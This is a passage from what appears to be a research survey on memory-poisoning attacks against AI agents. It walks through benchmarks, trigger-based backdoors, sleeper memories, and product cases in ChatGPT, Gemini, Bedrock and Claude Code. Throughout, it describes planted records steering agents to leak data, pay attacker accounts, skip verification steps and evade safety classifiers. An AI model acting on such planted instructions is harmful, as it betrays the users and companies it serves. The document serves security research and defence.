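| ER-MIA | 38.0% | 71.2% | 29.0% | 76% |
| Sleeper | 40.6% | 80.5% | 35.7% | 88% |
| GhostWriter | 41.8% | 75.8% | 32.0% | 77% |
| MINJA | 58.3% | 87.6% | 48.2% | 83% |
| MemMorph | 63.0% | 85.8% | 54.3% | 86% |
| PipePoison | 76.1% | 94.2% | 73.4% | 96% |

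Retrieval rates exceed write rates because retrieval has a looser criterion. A write counts only if the stored record keeps the attacker's aim, while a retrieval counts if any record derived from the planted text comes back, even one that has lost its harmful part. Multiplying the two columns would therefore be a mistake.

All seven attacks failed most often at the step of writing the harmful content to memory. Once a record with that content was stored, it influenced the agent in at least three cases out of four. The figures for the older attacks may be too low, because Zang and colleagues ran them as baselines for their own and had to adapt MINJA and ER-MIA to work through outside content.

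The stages also interfere with each other. For four of the earlier attacks, Zang and colleagues placed the attacker's original text directly in the store, and the agent retrieved it in 93.1 per cent of cases. When the memory system processed the text first, the rate fell to 77.9 per cent, because summarising and rewording had removed some of the words that matched later requests. Wording aimed at retrieval also lowered the share of successful writes, from 59.4 to 47.3 per cent. An attacker who fills a supplier email with invoice vocabulary may make the resulting note easier to find but less likely to be saved with the outside address intact.

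### MemoryDojo

MemoryDojo is a benchmark that follows a single planted text through a series of sessions. Yang and colleagues describe the agent's memory with two equations:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ is the content of the memory after session t. The update U produces it from the previous memory and the record of the session, τₜ, which includes the request, the tool calls, their results and the answer. The retrieval function ρ takes the user's new request, xₜ, and returns the context cₜ that the software adds to it. Retrieval happens before the session and the update happens after it, so ρ can only read what earlier sessions stored. If the assistant reads the supplier's email in session 5, the planted detail first appears in M₅, and session 6 is the first that can retrieve it. If the email causes the assistant to do something harmful in session 5 itself, that is ordinary prompt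 injection.

The tasks involve office work, travel, banking and Slack. In the main test, Yang and colleagues ran 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna and added the planted text to one tool result in the first task. These are the results for texts they had not tuned to a particular memory system:

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved, per later task | Acted on, when retrieved | Acted on, per later task |
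|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% |

Multiplying the second and third columns gives the fourth here because all three come from the same runs and the same later tasks. Four of the systems stored the text almost every time, and the agent acted on it in just under a quarter of the tasks in which it was retrieved. Differences in retrieval therefore account for nearly all of the difference between A-Mem's 21 per cent and Graphiti's 7.8 per cent.

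Graphiti's rate is low because it stores the full text of each session but answers searches with short facts extracted from that text. In one banking run, the store held the planted text word for word, but the returned facts left it out. The five systems also return different amounts of text, so the table compares complete products and can't isolate the effect of any one search method.

A planted text can become easier to retrieve after the agent has used it. If the agent follows the planted instruction, its action becomes part of the session record, and the next update may save that action as a new memory. Among the tasks in the main test that retrieved planted content, 18 to 40 per cent retrieved at least one of these later copies, depending on the system.

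Yang and colleagues then filled the memory with about 48 sessions of harmless conversation before a mixed sequence of tasks from all four areas. Every system retrieved the planted text less often than in the same sequences without that history. For A-Mem and Memora, retrieval fell by more than 30 per cent, while the chance that the agent acted on a retrieved text stayed at about 12 per cent, so the protection came from other memories competing with the planted text for retrieval. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 55.7 to 7.9 per cent, and the agent never acted on the text. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories affected what Letta promoted to its core blocks.

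Even so, an attack that rarely succeeds on any single task can still affect a large share of victims over a series of tasks. With the history in place, the agent using Memora acted on the planted text in only 5.3 per cent of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45 per cent of the sequences.

### Dormancy

The clerks could ask the accounts assistant about Harlow's deliveries for months without it retrieving the billing detail, and nothing in the assistant's behaviour would reveal it. How long the record stays dormant depends largely on its subject. A false preference about all outgoing email will be retrieved sooner than one about a supplier that invoices once a year.

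An earlier attack, AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024), gave the attacker more control over when a planted record was retrieved. Like the later MemPoison, it relied on a trigger phrase. Chen and colleagues chose the phrase so that any request containing it would land in a separate region of the embedding space, far from ordinary requests. The poisoned records contained the same phrase and lay in the same region, so requests with the trigger retrieved them and other requests did not. In tests on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent, 82 per cent of retrievals succeeded, and the attack achieved its final effect in 63 per cent of cases. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of the records were poisoned, and normal performance fell by less than 1 per cent.

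AgentPoison is now mainly of historical interest, because its assumptions are hard to meet. The attacker must be able to add records directly to the store, and the victim's request must contain the trigger, a phrase chosen by the attacker that the user has no reason to type. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had full access to the embedding model when choosing the trigger, although they found that triggers often worked on other embedding models too.

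Pulipaka and colleagues removed both requirements in an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls only content the assistant reads, such as a document or web page, and uses it to plant a false memory about the user. An ordinary request on the right subject then takes the place of the trigger. In one of their examples, the false memory is that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. This memory has no effect until the user exports a file.

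Researchers tested 700 combinations of document and false memory, then tried 400 of the false memories in new conversations without the document. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8 per cent of the false memories and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, saving only 15 of the 200 memories meant to cause actions. Assistants that retrieved a false memory took the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89 per cent of tests, depending on the model.

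That last range excludes cases where the false memory was not saved or not retrieved. Pulipaka and colleagues tested the later stages separately from the writing stage so that models that rarely saved a false memory would still provide enough cases. When they combined all three stages, using a separate memory manager for retrieval, the attack succeeded in 41.0 to 73.9 per cent of the tests of conversational behaviour. For actions on tasks close to the attacker's goal, the highest success rate was 66 per cent.

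Zang and colleagues include this attack in their comparison under the name "Sleeper". They measured a write rate of 40.6 per cent on GPT-5.4, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues report more than 97 per cent on the same model. Zang and colleagues used different memory systems, and their agents received the planted text as one of three items returned by a tool.

How long a record can remain dormant depends on the memory system. In MemoryDojo's mixed sequences of up to 60 tasks, most systems retrieved the planted text less often as tasks accumulated. Letta, which keeps its core blocks permanently loaded, still retrieved it in more than half of the tasks that took place more than 30 sessions after planting. Trojan Hippo, an attack described in the next section, survived 100 sessions.

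## How a retrieved record leads to a privileged tool call

When the second clerk asks for the month's invoices, the assistant retrieves the planted note. The attacker needs no new permission, because the note only has to change the model's next tool call.

If the software puts the note into the system prompt, the note has more authority than the email it came from, because developers train models to trust the system prompt more than tool results. Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojan Hippo* that a planted memory therefore bypasses defences that look for instructions in tool results, and even benefits from the model's trained trust in the system prompt.

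### Five ways of steering a call

A record can supply a value, state a rule, make one tool look preferable, remove or reorder a step, or provide a past case to imitate. To illustrate these, suppose the company gives the accounts assistant three more tools: one pays suppliers, one checks a supplier's details against an approved register, and one uploads files to a sharing site.

| What the record does | Planted note about Harlow Paper | What the assistant then does |
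|---|---|---|
| Supplies a value | Harlow has a new bank account | Pays a genuine invoice into the attacker's account |
| States a rule | Copies of Harlow's invoices go to an outside address | Adds a recipient the clerk did not mention |
| Makes one tool look preferable | Emails to Harlow often bounce, while the sharing site works | Uploads the invoices to the sharing site |
| Removes or reorders a step | Harlow's details need no further checks | Pays without consulting the register |
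| Offers a past case | A successful invoice run included an outside auditor | Includes the same "auditor" this month |

A single note can combine several of these. The billing detail in the supplier's email contains both a rule and the address the assistant needs to follow it.

Poisoned records affect the agent's tool calls in different ways. With a false account number, the agent calls the same tools in the same order as in a legitimate payment, but one argument is wrong. A note about bouncing emails changes which tool the assistant uses. A note that removes a check makes the agent skip a call it should have made.

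### False values and false rules

A false value can mislead even a careful model. If the assistant can find Harlow's account number only in the notes, the planted number is the only candidate, and nothing in the clerk's request contradicts it. GhostWriter's false email address for a colleague worked this way. But the planted value has an effect only when a task calls for it.

A false rule works only if the model accepts that it applies. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested rules that look like company policy. They targeted a pipeline of three agents that share a vector store and prepare financial reports. One agent fetches customer records, another summarises regulatory trends and the third writes a report for the board. The attacker uploads a document formatted as a compliance policy. In later sessions, the agents retrieve it and put customer identifiers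 in the report, which the company's real policy forbids.

The researchers wrote 70 such documents, 50 for finance and 20 for health records. In 59 of the 65 cases they counted as valid (91 per cent), the agents cited the planted document in their written reasoning as the authority for including the identifier, and then included it. The documents contained no obvious command for a filter to catch. AprielGuard, a safety classifier whose training covered memory poisoning, missed 65 of the 70, although it flagged every record from MINJA and AgentPoison.

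The harm in this experiment was a forbidden identifier in a report. None of the 59 cases shows an agent sending data out or making a payment because of the document. An agent's stated reason is also imperfect evidence of what caused its behaviour. Ahad and colleagues provide some causal evidence from a counterfactual test, which identified the responsible entry in 87.5 per cent of cases without a false alarm.

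Ahad and colleagues applied an existing method for tracing agent failures to 64 cases with confirmed harm, and it identified the model as the cause in every case. The mistake is understandable, since the agent itself wrote the identifier into the report and explained why. Ahad and colleagues also prove that a misaligned agent with a clean memory could produce the same session logs as a sound agent with a poisoned one. A company that draws the wrong conclusion may retrain the model and leave the document in the store, so the next report contains the identifier again. The proof concerns audits of the model, so a team that also examines the store can still find the document.

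A record's wording may matter more than the source it cites. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that agents followed confidently worded memories whether or not the memories named a source, and even when the claimed authority was forged. False claims led agents to wrongly grant some things and wrongly refuse others.

The same study found that an agent can record a tentative remark as a settled fact, and the resulting errors appeared in all five models tested. The accounts assistant's note about the outside address has the same problem. It leaves out that a supplier asked for the copies, which would have been a reason for caution.

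### Changing which tool the agent uses

An agent's control flow is the sequence in which it chooses and runs its tools. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced Memory Control Flow Attacks, in which a stored preference changes that sequence. They took 36 tools from the LangChain framework's collection and 36 from LlamaIndex's, and gave each tool a "risky" copy with the same function. In the main test, the copy's description carried a warning and the system prompt told the agent to prefer the safe original.

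Each trial began with a message asking the agent to remember that the user always wanted the risky tool. The researchers then rebuilt the agent to clear its working context and gave it a harmless task, such as drafting a polite reply. They counted the attack as successful if the agent's first tool call was to the risky tool.

| Framework | Model | Chose the risky tool | Chose it when system rules had priority | Broke the required order of steps |
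|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | GPT-5 mini | 100% | 8.3% | 69.4% |
| LangChain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 61.1% |
| LangChain | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex | GPT-5 mini | 97.2% | 5.6% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 58.3% | 52.8% |
| LlamaIndex | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |

The percentages are consistent with 36 cases per cell, so 97.2 per cent would mean one failure. When the researchers switched off memory retrieval, success fell to zero on all three models, even though the preference was still stored. The stored preference therefore caused the change.

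These rates are weaker evidence that models ignore their instructions than the warning labels might suggest. The system prompt also told the agent to read the user's stored preference and gave that preference priority over the default guidelines, so an agent that chose the risky tool was following one of two conflicting instructions from its developer. When a weaker instruction only allowed the agent to prioritise the preference, the success rate still never fell below 91.7 per cent.

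For the second column of results, Xu and colleagues stored system rules separately from user preferences and told the agent to ignore any preference that conflicted with a rule. GPT-5 mini then chose the risky tool in fewer than 10% of cases, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still chose it in most cases on LangChain and in every case on LlamaIndex. When an attack succeeded, the agent had often retrieved both the rule and the preference and treated the strongly worded preference as a rule.

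A correction from the user did not help for long. After an agent had used the risky tool, the researchers told it to use safe tools instead, but in every trial on all three models, it retrieved the old preference on later tasks and used the risky tool again. Similarly, the accounts assistant may return to the sharing site after a clerk tells it to stop, as long as the planted note remains in the store.

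An attacker can also influence the choice of tool without stating a preference. In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026; not the MemGhost team) planted three records per scenario, each giving a different kind of reason to use a dangerous tool: a technical fact, a report of a past incident and a recommended practice. In a typical task, an agent looking after a server should examine its logs to find a fault, but it also has a legitimate tool that shuts the server down at once. The planted records make an immediate shutdown look sensible.

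The test agent used Mem0, with 300 harmless records in the store for each scenario. The tasks came from three tool-use benchmarks, with three scenarios from each and 200 tasks per scenario. The researchers ran the tasks on ten models and wrote the planted records directly into the store.

| Benchmark | A planted record was in the context (average) | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
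| MetaTool | 93.8% | 70.1% (Qwen2.5-32B) | 85.9% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| τ²-Bench | 90.5% | 50.5% (GPT-OSS-20B) | 72.4% (Llama-3-70B) |
| ToolBench | 92.6% | 64.3% (Qwen2.5-7B) | 84.7% (Claude Opus 4.1) |

The headline figure of 85.9 per cent is the highest result from 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The main comparison does not include an unpoisoned memory store, so in some successes the agent may have chosen the dangerous tool anyway. It also covers only a single choice of tool, and in a longer task a later check or a human approval could still stop the action.

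When Zhang and colleagues delivered the records through ordinary conversation, so that Mem0 could rewrite them before storage, the success rate fell by an average of 9.9 percentage points across four of the models.

MemMorph also shows that the content of a retrieved record affects what the agent does with it. On τ²-Bench, averaged over the ten models, an earlier attack called PoisonedRAG got a planted record into the context in 78.4 per cent of tasks but succeeded in only 40.7 per cent. MemMorph got one into the context in 90.5 per cent and succeeded in 59.2 per cent. It improved success more than retrieval, so its records were probably also more persuasive once the model had read them.

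Part of that persuasiveness may come from apparent agreement between sources. When the researchers planted three records of the same kind on MetaTool, apparently with Llama-3-8B as the agent's model, success fell from 78.6 to 59.4 per cent. The agent also retrieved these records somewhat less often, which explains some of the drop. But a statistic, an incident report and a policy that all support the same conclusion resemble independent evidence, even though one attacker wrote all three.

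### Removing a check

Skipping a step can be more dangerous than choosing the wrong tool, because the skipped step might have caught the attack. Xu and colleagues give the example of a payment workflow in which the agent runs a risk check, verifies the user's identity, makes the payment and logs it. They had the agent store a preference for a "fast flow" that might skip some of the safety steps. In a later session, the user asked the agent to transfer 100 dollars between two accounts and to follow its workflow. The agent called the payment tool without running either check.

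Every tool in this example is legitimate and the user asked for the payment, so a list of approved tools would not stop the agent. The accounts assistant could pay Harlow with its normal payment tool and still cause a loss, because it had not compared the account number with the register.

In workflows of this kind, the agents broke the required order in 52.8 to 69.4 per cent of cases (last column of the control-flow table), well below the rates for choosing the risky tool. Weakening the instruction to follow stored preferences made little difference. On LangChain, GPT-5 mini's rate fell from 69.4 to 66.7 per cent, and on LlamaIndex the rates did not change for any of the three models.

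Xu and colleagues do not establish why agents skipped steps less readily than they switched tools. One possible reason is that a preference for one tool affects a single choice, while a preference for a faster workflow leaves the model to decide which steps to omit. The system prompt in these tests gave stored preferences more authority than a real payments system has to give them. If a developer puts the checks inside the payment tool, the model no longer decides whether to run them.

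### Imitating a past case

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) studies an attack on case banks that exploits the model's tendency to copy past actions that appear to have worked. A planted case describes an ordinary task, marks it as validated or safe and includes a harmful step, such as skipping a data check, marking a failed run as successful or uploading results to an outside server. The attack does not include an instruction to repeat the step.

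The experiment used GPT-4o in DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent in the MetaGPT framework. The attacker supplies a README file containing harmless and harmful "successes", together with code that writes them to the agent's memory. The agent reads the file, runs the code and keeps the resulting store for later sessions. It then searches the store by shared words and by embedding similarity, and combines the results, so a planted case can enter the context through either search.

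The agent that Srivastava and He describe saves each task it judges successful as a new case, so it can copy the harmful step into its own records, as in MemoryDojo. Deleting the original planted case would then leave the copies in place.

According to Ahad and colleagues' summary of MemoryGraft, roughly ten planted records in a store of 110 made up about 48 per cent of the records retrieved. This figure measures how often the agent retrieved the planted records, not the share of tasks in which GPT-4o copied them. The attack also assumes that the agent runs code it finds in a stranger's document. An attacker who can get the agent to do that may be able to cause serious damage immediately, without using its memory.

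### Trojan Hippo from email to leak

The experiments above mostly begin with a record already in the store or test a single decision about tools. Piet and colleagues followed an attack from the first email to the final leak. Their agent is an email assistant built with LangChain that can read, search, send and forward messages. The attack, called Trojan Hippo, has five stages:

1. The attacker sends the user an email with instructions hidden in it, and the assistant reads it while going through the inbox.
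2. The memory system stores the planted text, without any sign that the user would notice.
3. The user has a series of harmless conversations with the assistant.
4. The user raises a sensitive subject, for instance by mentioning their income in a question about tax.
5. The assistant follows the stored instructions and emails the user's message to the attacker.

The planted record contains both a rule (when to send data) and a value (where to send it). It also goes further than the invoice note, which only had to add a recipient to an email the clerk had asked the assistant to send. Here the user wanted tax advice, and the assistant made an outgoing call that nobody had requested.

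Piet and colleagues tested four types of memory. With explicit memory, the agent saves items through a tool and the software places the whole list in the system prompt. With Mem0, the software retrieves the ten extracted facts closest to the user's message. The RAG version stores the conversation in chunks of 512 characters and retrieves the closest eight. The sliding-window version keeps the whole history in the context instead of a separate store, and drops the oldest text when the window is full.

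The sensitive subjects were finance, health, law, tax and identity documents. An automated search adapted the attacker's email to each subject and memory type, using a training copy of the assistant. The researchers then tried the email on conversations with different wording and personal details. These are the success rates after 100 harmless sessions, with no defence in place:

| Memory type | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, with emails prepared for GPT-5-mini |
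|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit memory | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| RAG | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Sliding window | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| No memory | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The reported success range of "85 to 100 per cent" covers only the best result for each of the first two models, 85 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 100 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the four memory types, the lowest rate was 15 per cent. Each percentage is based on about 20 test cases, so a five-point difference between two rates may reflect a single case.

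The rates cover the whole chain, so a low rate can have more than one cause. With explicit memory, the model has to call the tool that saves the record. GPT-5-mini's 15 per cent may therefore mean that it often failed to store the instructions, and does not show that it would have refused to send the data. GPT-5 also faced an easier test than the other two models, because nobody had adapted the emails to it. Piet and colleagues expect higher rates with adapted emails but did not test this.

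On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack's success rate was high immediately after the planting and did not steadily decline over the 100 sessions. It did depend on the sessions' content and order. The researchers repeated the test 20 times on the RAG and sliding-window versions, with the 100 conversations in random orders. The success rates had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points with RAG and 33 with the sliding window. With the sliding window, the attack succeeded every time in 14 of the 20 runs and much less often in the other six.

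The attacker in these tests knew the system prompt, the type of memory and the available tools. Piet and colleagues argue that someone could learn much of this by setting up a similar assistant and probing it. The results therefore describe a well-prepared attacker, as they do for MemGhost. The four defences the researchers tried reduced the attack's success rate to between 0 and 5 per cent in most configurations, though some also stopped the assistant from doing useful work.

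### When a retrieved record does nothing

Even a record at the top of the search results may have no effect. Leong showed this with GPT-4.1 and a case bank modelled on MINJA. The planted case described an earlier task in which the agent had sent material to an outside address. The software put the four closest cases into the context, and the agent then carried out a similar task. Leong tested six kinds of task with two versions of the planted case. One presented sending material outside as established practice, and the other as a mandatory audit rule.

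| Task | Established practice | Mandatory audit rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting follow-up | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| Incident report | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 58 of 60 |
| Budget and expenses | 14 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 18 of 60 |
| Client deliverable | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 60 |
| Project status | 1 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 60 |
| Compliance report | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |

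The planted case was in the context in all 360 trials, and its median rank was first for every combination of task and version. Competition from other records therefore can't explain the differences. GPT-4.1 copied the planted case in every meeting follow-up but never in a compliance report.

A success means the agent sent or drafted an email to the outside address. Only 3 of the 141 successes were drafts with no email sent. In 288 trials of this attack and a related one, all run without a planted record, the agents never sent anything outside, so the planted records seem to have caused the successes.

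Leong attributes the variation to how plausible an outside recipient seemed for each task. This fits the meeting follow-ups, since people often send notes outside the company. It is less clear why incident reports were so vulnerable. The audit rule failed every time for the compliance report, where an attacker might have expected it to work well. For budgets and expenses, the task closest to the accounts assistant's work, the appeal to established practice worked more than three times as often as the audit rule.

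The researcher tested only one planted text for each combination of task and version, 30 times, so the results can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the text. A different compliance case might have worked, and even with the same text, no successes in 30 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11 per cent. The main finding, that a demonstration on one task is a poor guide to how the same agent will behave on another, does not depend on the exact rates.

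Leong's test of exact-key retrieval shows a similar gap on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the planted email rule was only in the store, the agent fetched it in all 108 trials, but the attack succeeded in only 36 (33.3 per cent). When the rule was already in the context, the attack succeeded in 41.7 per cent of trials, whether or not the store also held a copy.

The kind of privileged action also matters. In a further experiment, Leong planted a rule in GPT-4.1's context that called for sharing a document with an outsider. The agent never shared it in 360 trials, although it had readily emailed outsiders in the case-bank test. The two experiments presented the planted text differently, so the choice of tool may not fully explain the different results. Still, they suggest that a record that reliably makes the accounts assistant add an email recipient might fail to trigger a payment.

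Tests of newer models have not established how often agents act on what they retrieve. In MemoryDojo, GPT-5.6-Luna usually did not act on the planted text it retrieved. Leong also tried to test Claude Sonnet 5, but the 254 trials recorded no tool calls and produced no usable outcome, so they are not evidence that the model resists the attack.

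## Cases in deployed products

Researchers have also planted memories in publicly available products and services. Their reports usually describe one working example, which shows that an attack was possible but not how often it would succeed. The table lists the main cases in order of disclosure.

| Disclosed | Product | Who planted the text | Route into memory | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
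| September 2024 | ChatGPT app for macOS | A researcher | Web page or document | The app leaked later conversations |
| February 2025 | Gemini | A researcher | Document, then the user's reply | False answers |
| October 2025 | Amazon Bedrock Agents | Researchers | Web page, through a session summary | The agent leaked booking data |
| February 2026 | Several AI assistants | Real companies | Link with a ready-written prompt | Intended: favourable recommendations |
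| By April 2026 | Claude Code | Researchers | Script in an installed package | Insecure advice |
| August 2026 | None (a simulation) | A researcher | Hidden text on a web page | A fake company recommended |

### ChatGPT

Soon after OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that a website could write to that memory. He described the full attack in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on his blog, Embrace The Red. When a user asked ChatGPT to look at an untrusted page or document, instructions in the text made ChatGPT call its memory tool and save an order to send the user's messages to the attacker. Every new conversation then included that order, so the leak continued whatever the topic.

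ChatGPT's replies included an image whose address pointed to the attacker's server and contained the user's text. When the app tried to load the image, which could be invisible, it sent the text to the attacker. ChatGPT made no tool call to send the data, so this was not a privileged action in the strict sense, although it did the same damage as one.

OpenAI had known since April 2023 that images could be used to leak data. That December it added a check on image addresses, but only to the web version, and the macOS and Android apps came out in 2024 without it. Rehberger reported the false memories in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the ticket, classifying the issue as model safety rather than security. In June he sent a demonstration of the continuous leak. OpenAI fixed the leak in September with version 1.2024.247 of the app, but Embrace The Red noted at the time that websites and documents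 could still write to the memory.

A later attack, *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, relied on the same kind of write. When the user shared a file with ChatGPT, it saved the file's instructions to memory and then leaked data before answering each question. In a related attack, Radware extracted data through OpenAI's own servers as well as through images. Blocking one route for leaking data is therefore a fragile defence while outsiders can still write to the memory.

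### Gemini

Rehberger next tested the memory feature in Google's Gemini, then available only to Gemini Advanced subscribers. Gemini generally avoided calling sensitive tools while processing untrusted content, and this precaution seemed to cover the memory tool. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, he explained how to get around it with delayed tool invocation, in which the untrusted content sets up a tool call that happens only after the user's next message.

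His test document was an ordinary text about Albert Einstein with a hidden instruction at the start. Gemini's summary ended by asking whether the user wanted to know more. The summary also contained an instruction to save certain facts if the user gave a short answer such as "yes". When the user answered, Gemini treated the reply as a request to save them. It recorded that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat, and later gave the false age when he asked about his age. Dash and colleagues' conditional commands work in the same way.

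The planted memory changed Gemini's answers but did not lead to a privileged action. Gemini showed a notice when it saved something, with a link to the stored memories, so an attentive user could have caught the attack. MemGhost later used emails designed to avoid leaving such signs in the agent's reply.

Rehberger reported the memory attack to Google in December 2024, more than a year after he had reported delayed tool invocation. Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact, but left open whether the product team would fix it. The rating is reasonable for an attack that stores a false age in memory, but it depends on Gemini having no way to send data out. According to the news site Techzine, Google had stopped earlier leaks by restricting the links that Gemini could display, but did nothing more about the underlying problem.

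### Amazon Bedrock Agents

The third case includes every step from an outsider's text to a harmful tool call. In *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025), two researchers at Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describe attacking a travel assistant they built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial service for making agents. The assistant could book and cancel trips and read web pages, and it ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with Amazon's default prompts. The researchers had switched the memory on and left Bedrock Guardrails, an optional filter, off. They did not target any company's live service.

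In the Bedrock case, the attack reached memory through the summary written at the end of the session. The text that the model summarises includes web pages the agent has read, and the default prompt tells the model not to forget any detail. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

In the demonstration, the user asked about a national parks guide that contained invisible instructions. These imitated the format of the summarising prompt so that the model would treat them as part of its task. They were unrelated to the user's question, which the assistant answered normally. But the summary listed the attacker's instructions alongside the user's real goals.

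Several days later, the user returned to book a flight, and Bedrock placed the summary in the agent's system instructions. The agent made the booking, then used its tool for reading web pages to request a page on the attacker's server, with the booking details in the URL. This had the same effect as sending an email, though a developer sorting the agent's tools by purpose would probably have classed this one as a harmless reading tool.

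Amazon welcomed the research but considered the problem easy to mitigate by enabling Guardrails with its prompt-attack policy. Unit 42 agreed that this policy and Bedrock's default pre-processing prompt can stop the specific attack, and did not call the attack a vulnerability in Bedrock. Developers have to enable both protections themselves.

In April 2026, Unit 42 reported a separate weakness in Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for building and running agents. Its starter toolkit automatically created roles with far too broad permissions. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* explains that any agent could read and poison every other agent's memory in the same account. An attacker who had taken over one agent could therefore poison the others' memory without getting them to save anything. Amazon's cloud division replied that these roles "should never be used in a production system".

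### Promotional memories planted through links

Ordinary businesses have also tried to influence what AI assistants remember. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in. Microsoft found that some of these prompts also contained instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first, a practice it named AI recommendation poisoning. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links to AI assistants in email traffic. The prompts came from 31 companies, including one that sold security products and others in fields such as health, finance and law.

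The practice has spread partly because of ready-made tools. A free package called CiteMET supplies the code for the buttons, and sellers of such tools promise to help websites "build presence in AI memory".

A memory write that starts from one of these links looks more legitimate than one that starts from a web page or an email, because the prompt arrives as the user's own message and the assistant has no outside source to treat as untrusted. The user clicked the button but may never have read the prompt.

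Microsoft documented attempts to poison assistants' memory but did not count how many changed the memory or later answers. It noted that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier after a biased recommendation is hypothetical. The prompts were written to elicit favourable recommendations and contained no instructions to call tools, so any harmful payment would come from a person who trusted the advice.

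The memories could also help a more hostile attacker. Microsoft pointed out that many of the promoted sites have comments or forums. An assistant whose memory lists such a site as trusted may also treat whatever a stranger posts there as reliable.

Microsoft responded that it had added protections to its Copilot assistant and could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. The links had also targeted other companies' assistants.

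### MemoryTrap in Claude Code

Cisco's attack on Claude Code starts with a routine task, setting up a software project from a repository that the attacker controls. Claude Code offers to install the extra packages the project needs, and the user approves. The package manager, npm, lets a package run its own script during installation. The attacker's script overwrites the memory files of every project on the computer. It also changes a global setting so that the attacker's text enters the context before each prompt. A further change turns memory back on if the user has disabled it.

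None of the four write channels described earlier applies, because no model decides what to save. The script edits the files directly.

The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a set phrase, and Claude followed it each time. They then planted false security rules and asked where to store an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service. Claude recommended putting the key directly in the project's source code, where anyone with access to the code could read it. It gave no warning and offered to create the files. The demonstration ended with that advice and did not include a privileged action.

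Anthropic responded to this report by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. The company also told Cisco that it fully trusts the computer's user and, by extension, any script running as that user. Such scripts may change memories and settings by design, and users are responsible for checking the packages they install. Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, wrote for OWASP that the change was "the right fix for the path we found". The change reduced the authority of a planted memory but did not stop a script from planting one.

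MemoryTrap needs more access than the other attacks here. A script that can rewrite files in the user's home folder may also be able to steal keys from it without Claude's help. The attacker benefits from using the memory because the false rules remain after the user deletes the project.

In April 2026, Habler warned in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that a poisoned memory can also reach other users and the helper agents that an agent starts. In Cisco's demonstration, the poisoned memory affected all the projects on one computer and survived restarts, but Cisco did not demonstrate spread to a second user.

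### Forcepoint's simulated travel assistant

Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, published for the security company Forcepoint in August 2026, presents a proof of concept. In it, a travel assistant reads a web page about flight disruption. Hidden text on the page names a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings, and the assistant stores this as a fact. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends the fake company.

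The accompanying program is a short simulation without a language model. Its "agent" searches the page for three fixed patterns of wording, which match the planted text, and later repeats what it saved, so the outcome is built into the code. The program illustrates the mechanism clearly, but it is no evidence that any real assistant would store the claim or act on it, and no vendor had anything to fix. Only the agent's answer changes in the simulation, which falls well short of the "full agent compromise" that Faizan says memory poisoning leads to.

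TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* made the finding sound more immediate by presenting it together with earlier demonstrations on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Those demonstrations are better evidence about products in use than the finding itself.

### Use by attackers

Apart from the promotional links, all of these cases are demonstrations. In November 2026 David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, told IT Pro that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most examples came from researchers (O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*). He expected it to become a quiet way for attackers to keep their influence over a system.

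Microsoft's findings are compatible with this. They show that outsiders were already trying to plant memories at some scale by February 2026, but to market their own businesses. Neither source describes a criminal using a poisoned memory to make an agent send data or money.

The lack of known incidents is only weak evidence that there have been none. The harmful action may come weeks after the poisoned memory is stored, and an investigator may wrongly blame the model, as happened in Ahad and colleagues' tests.

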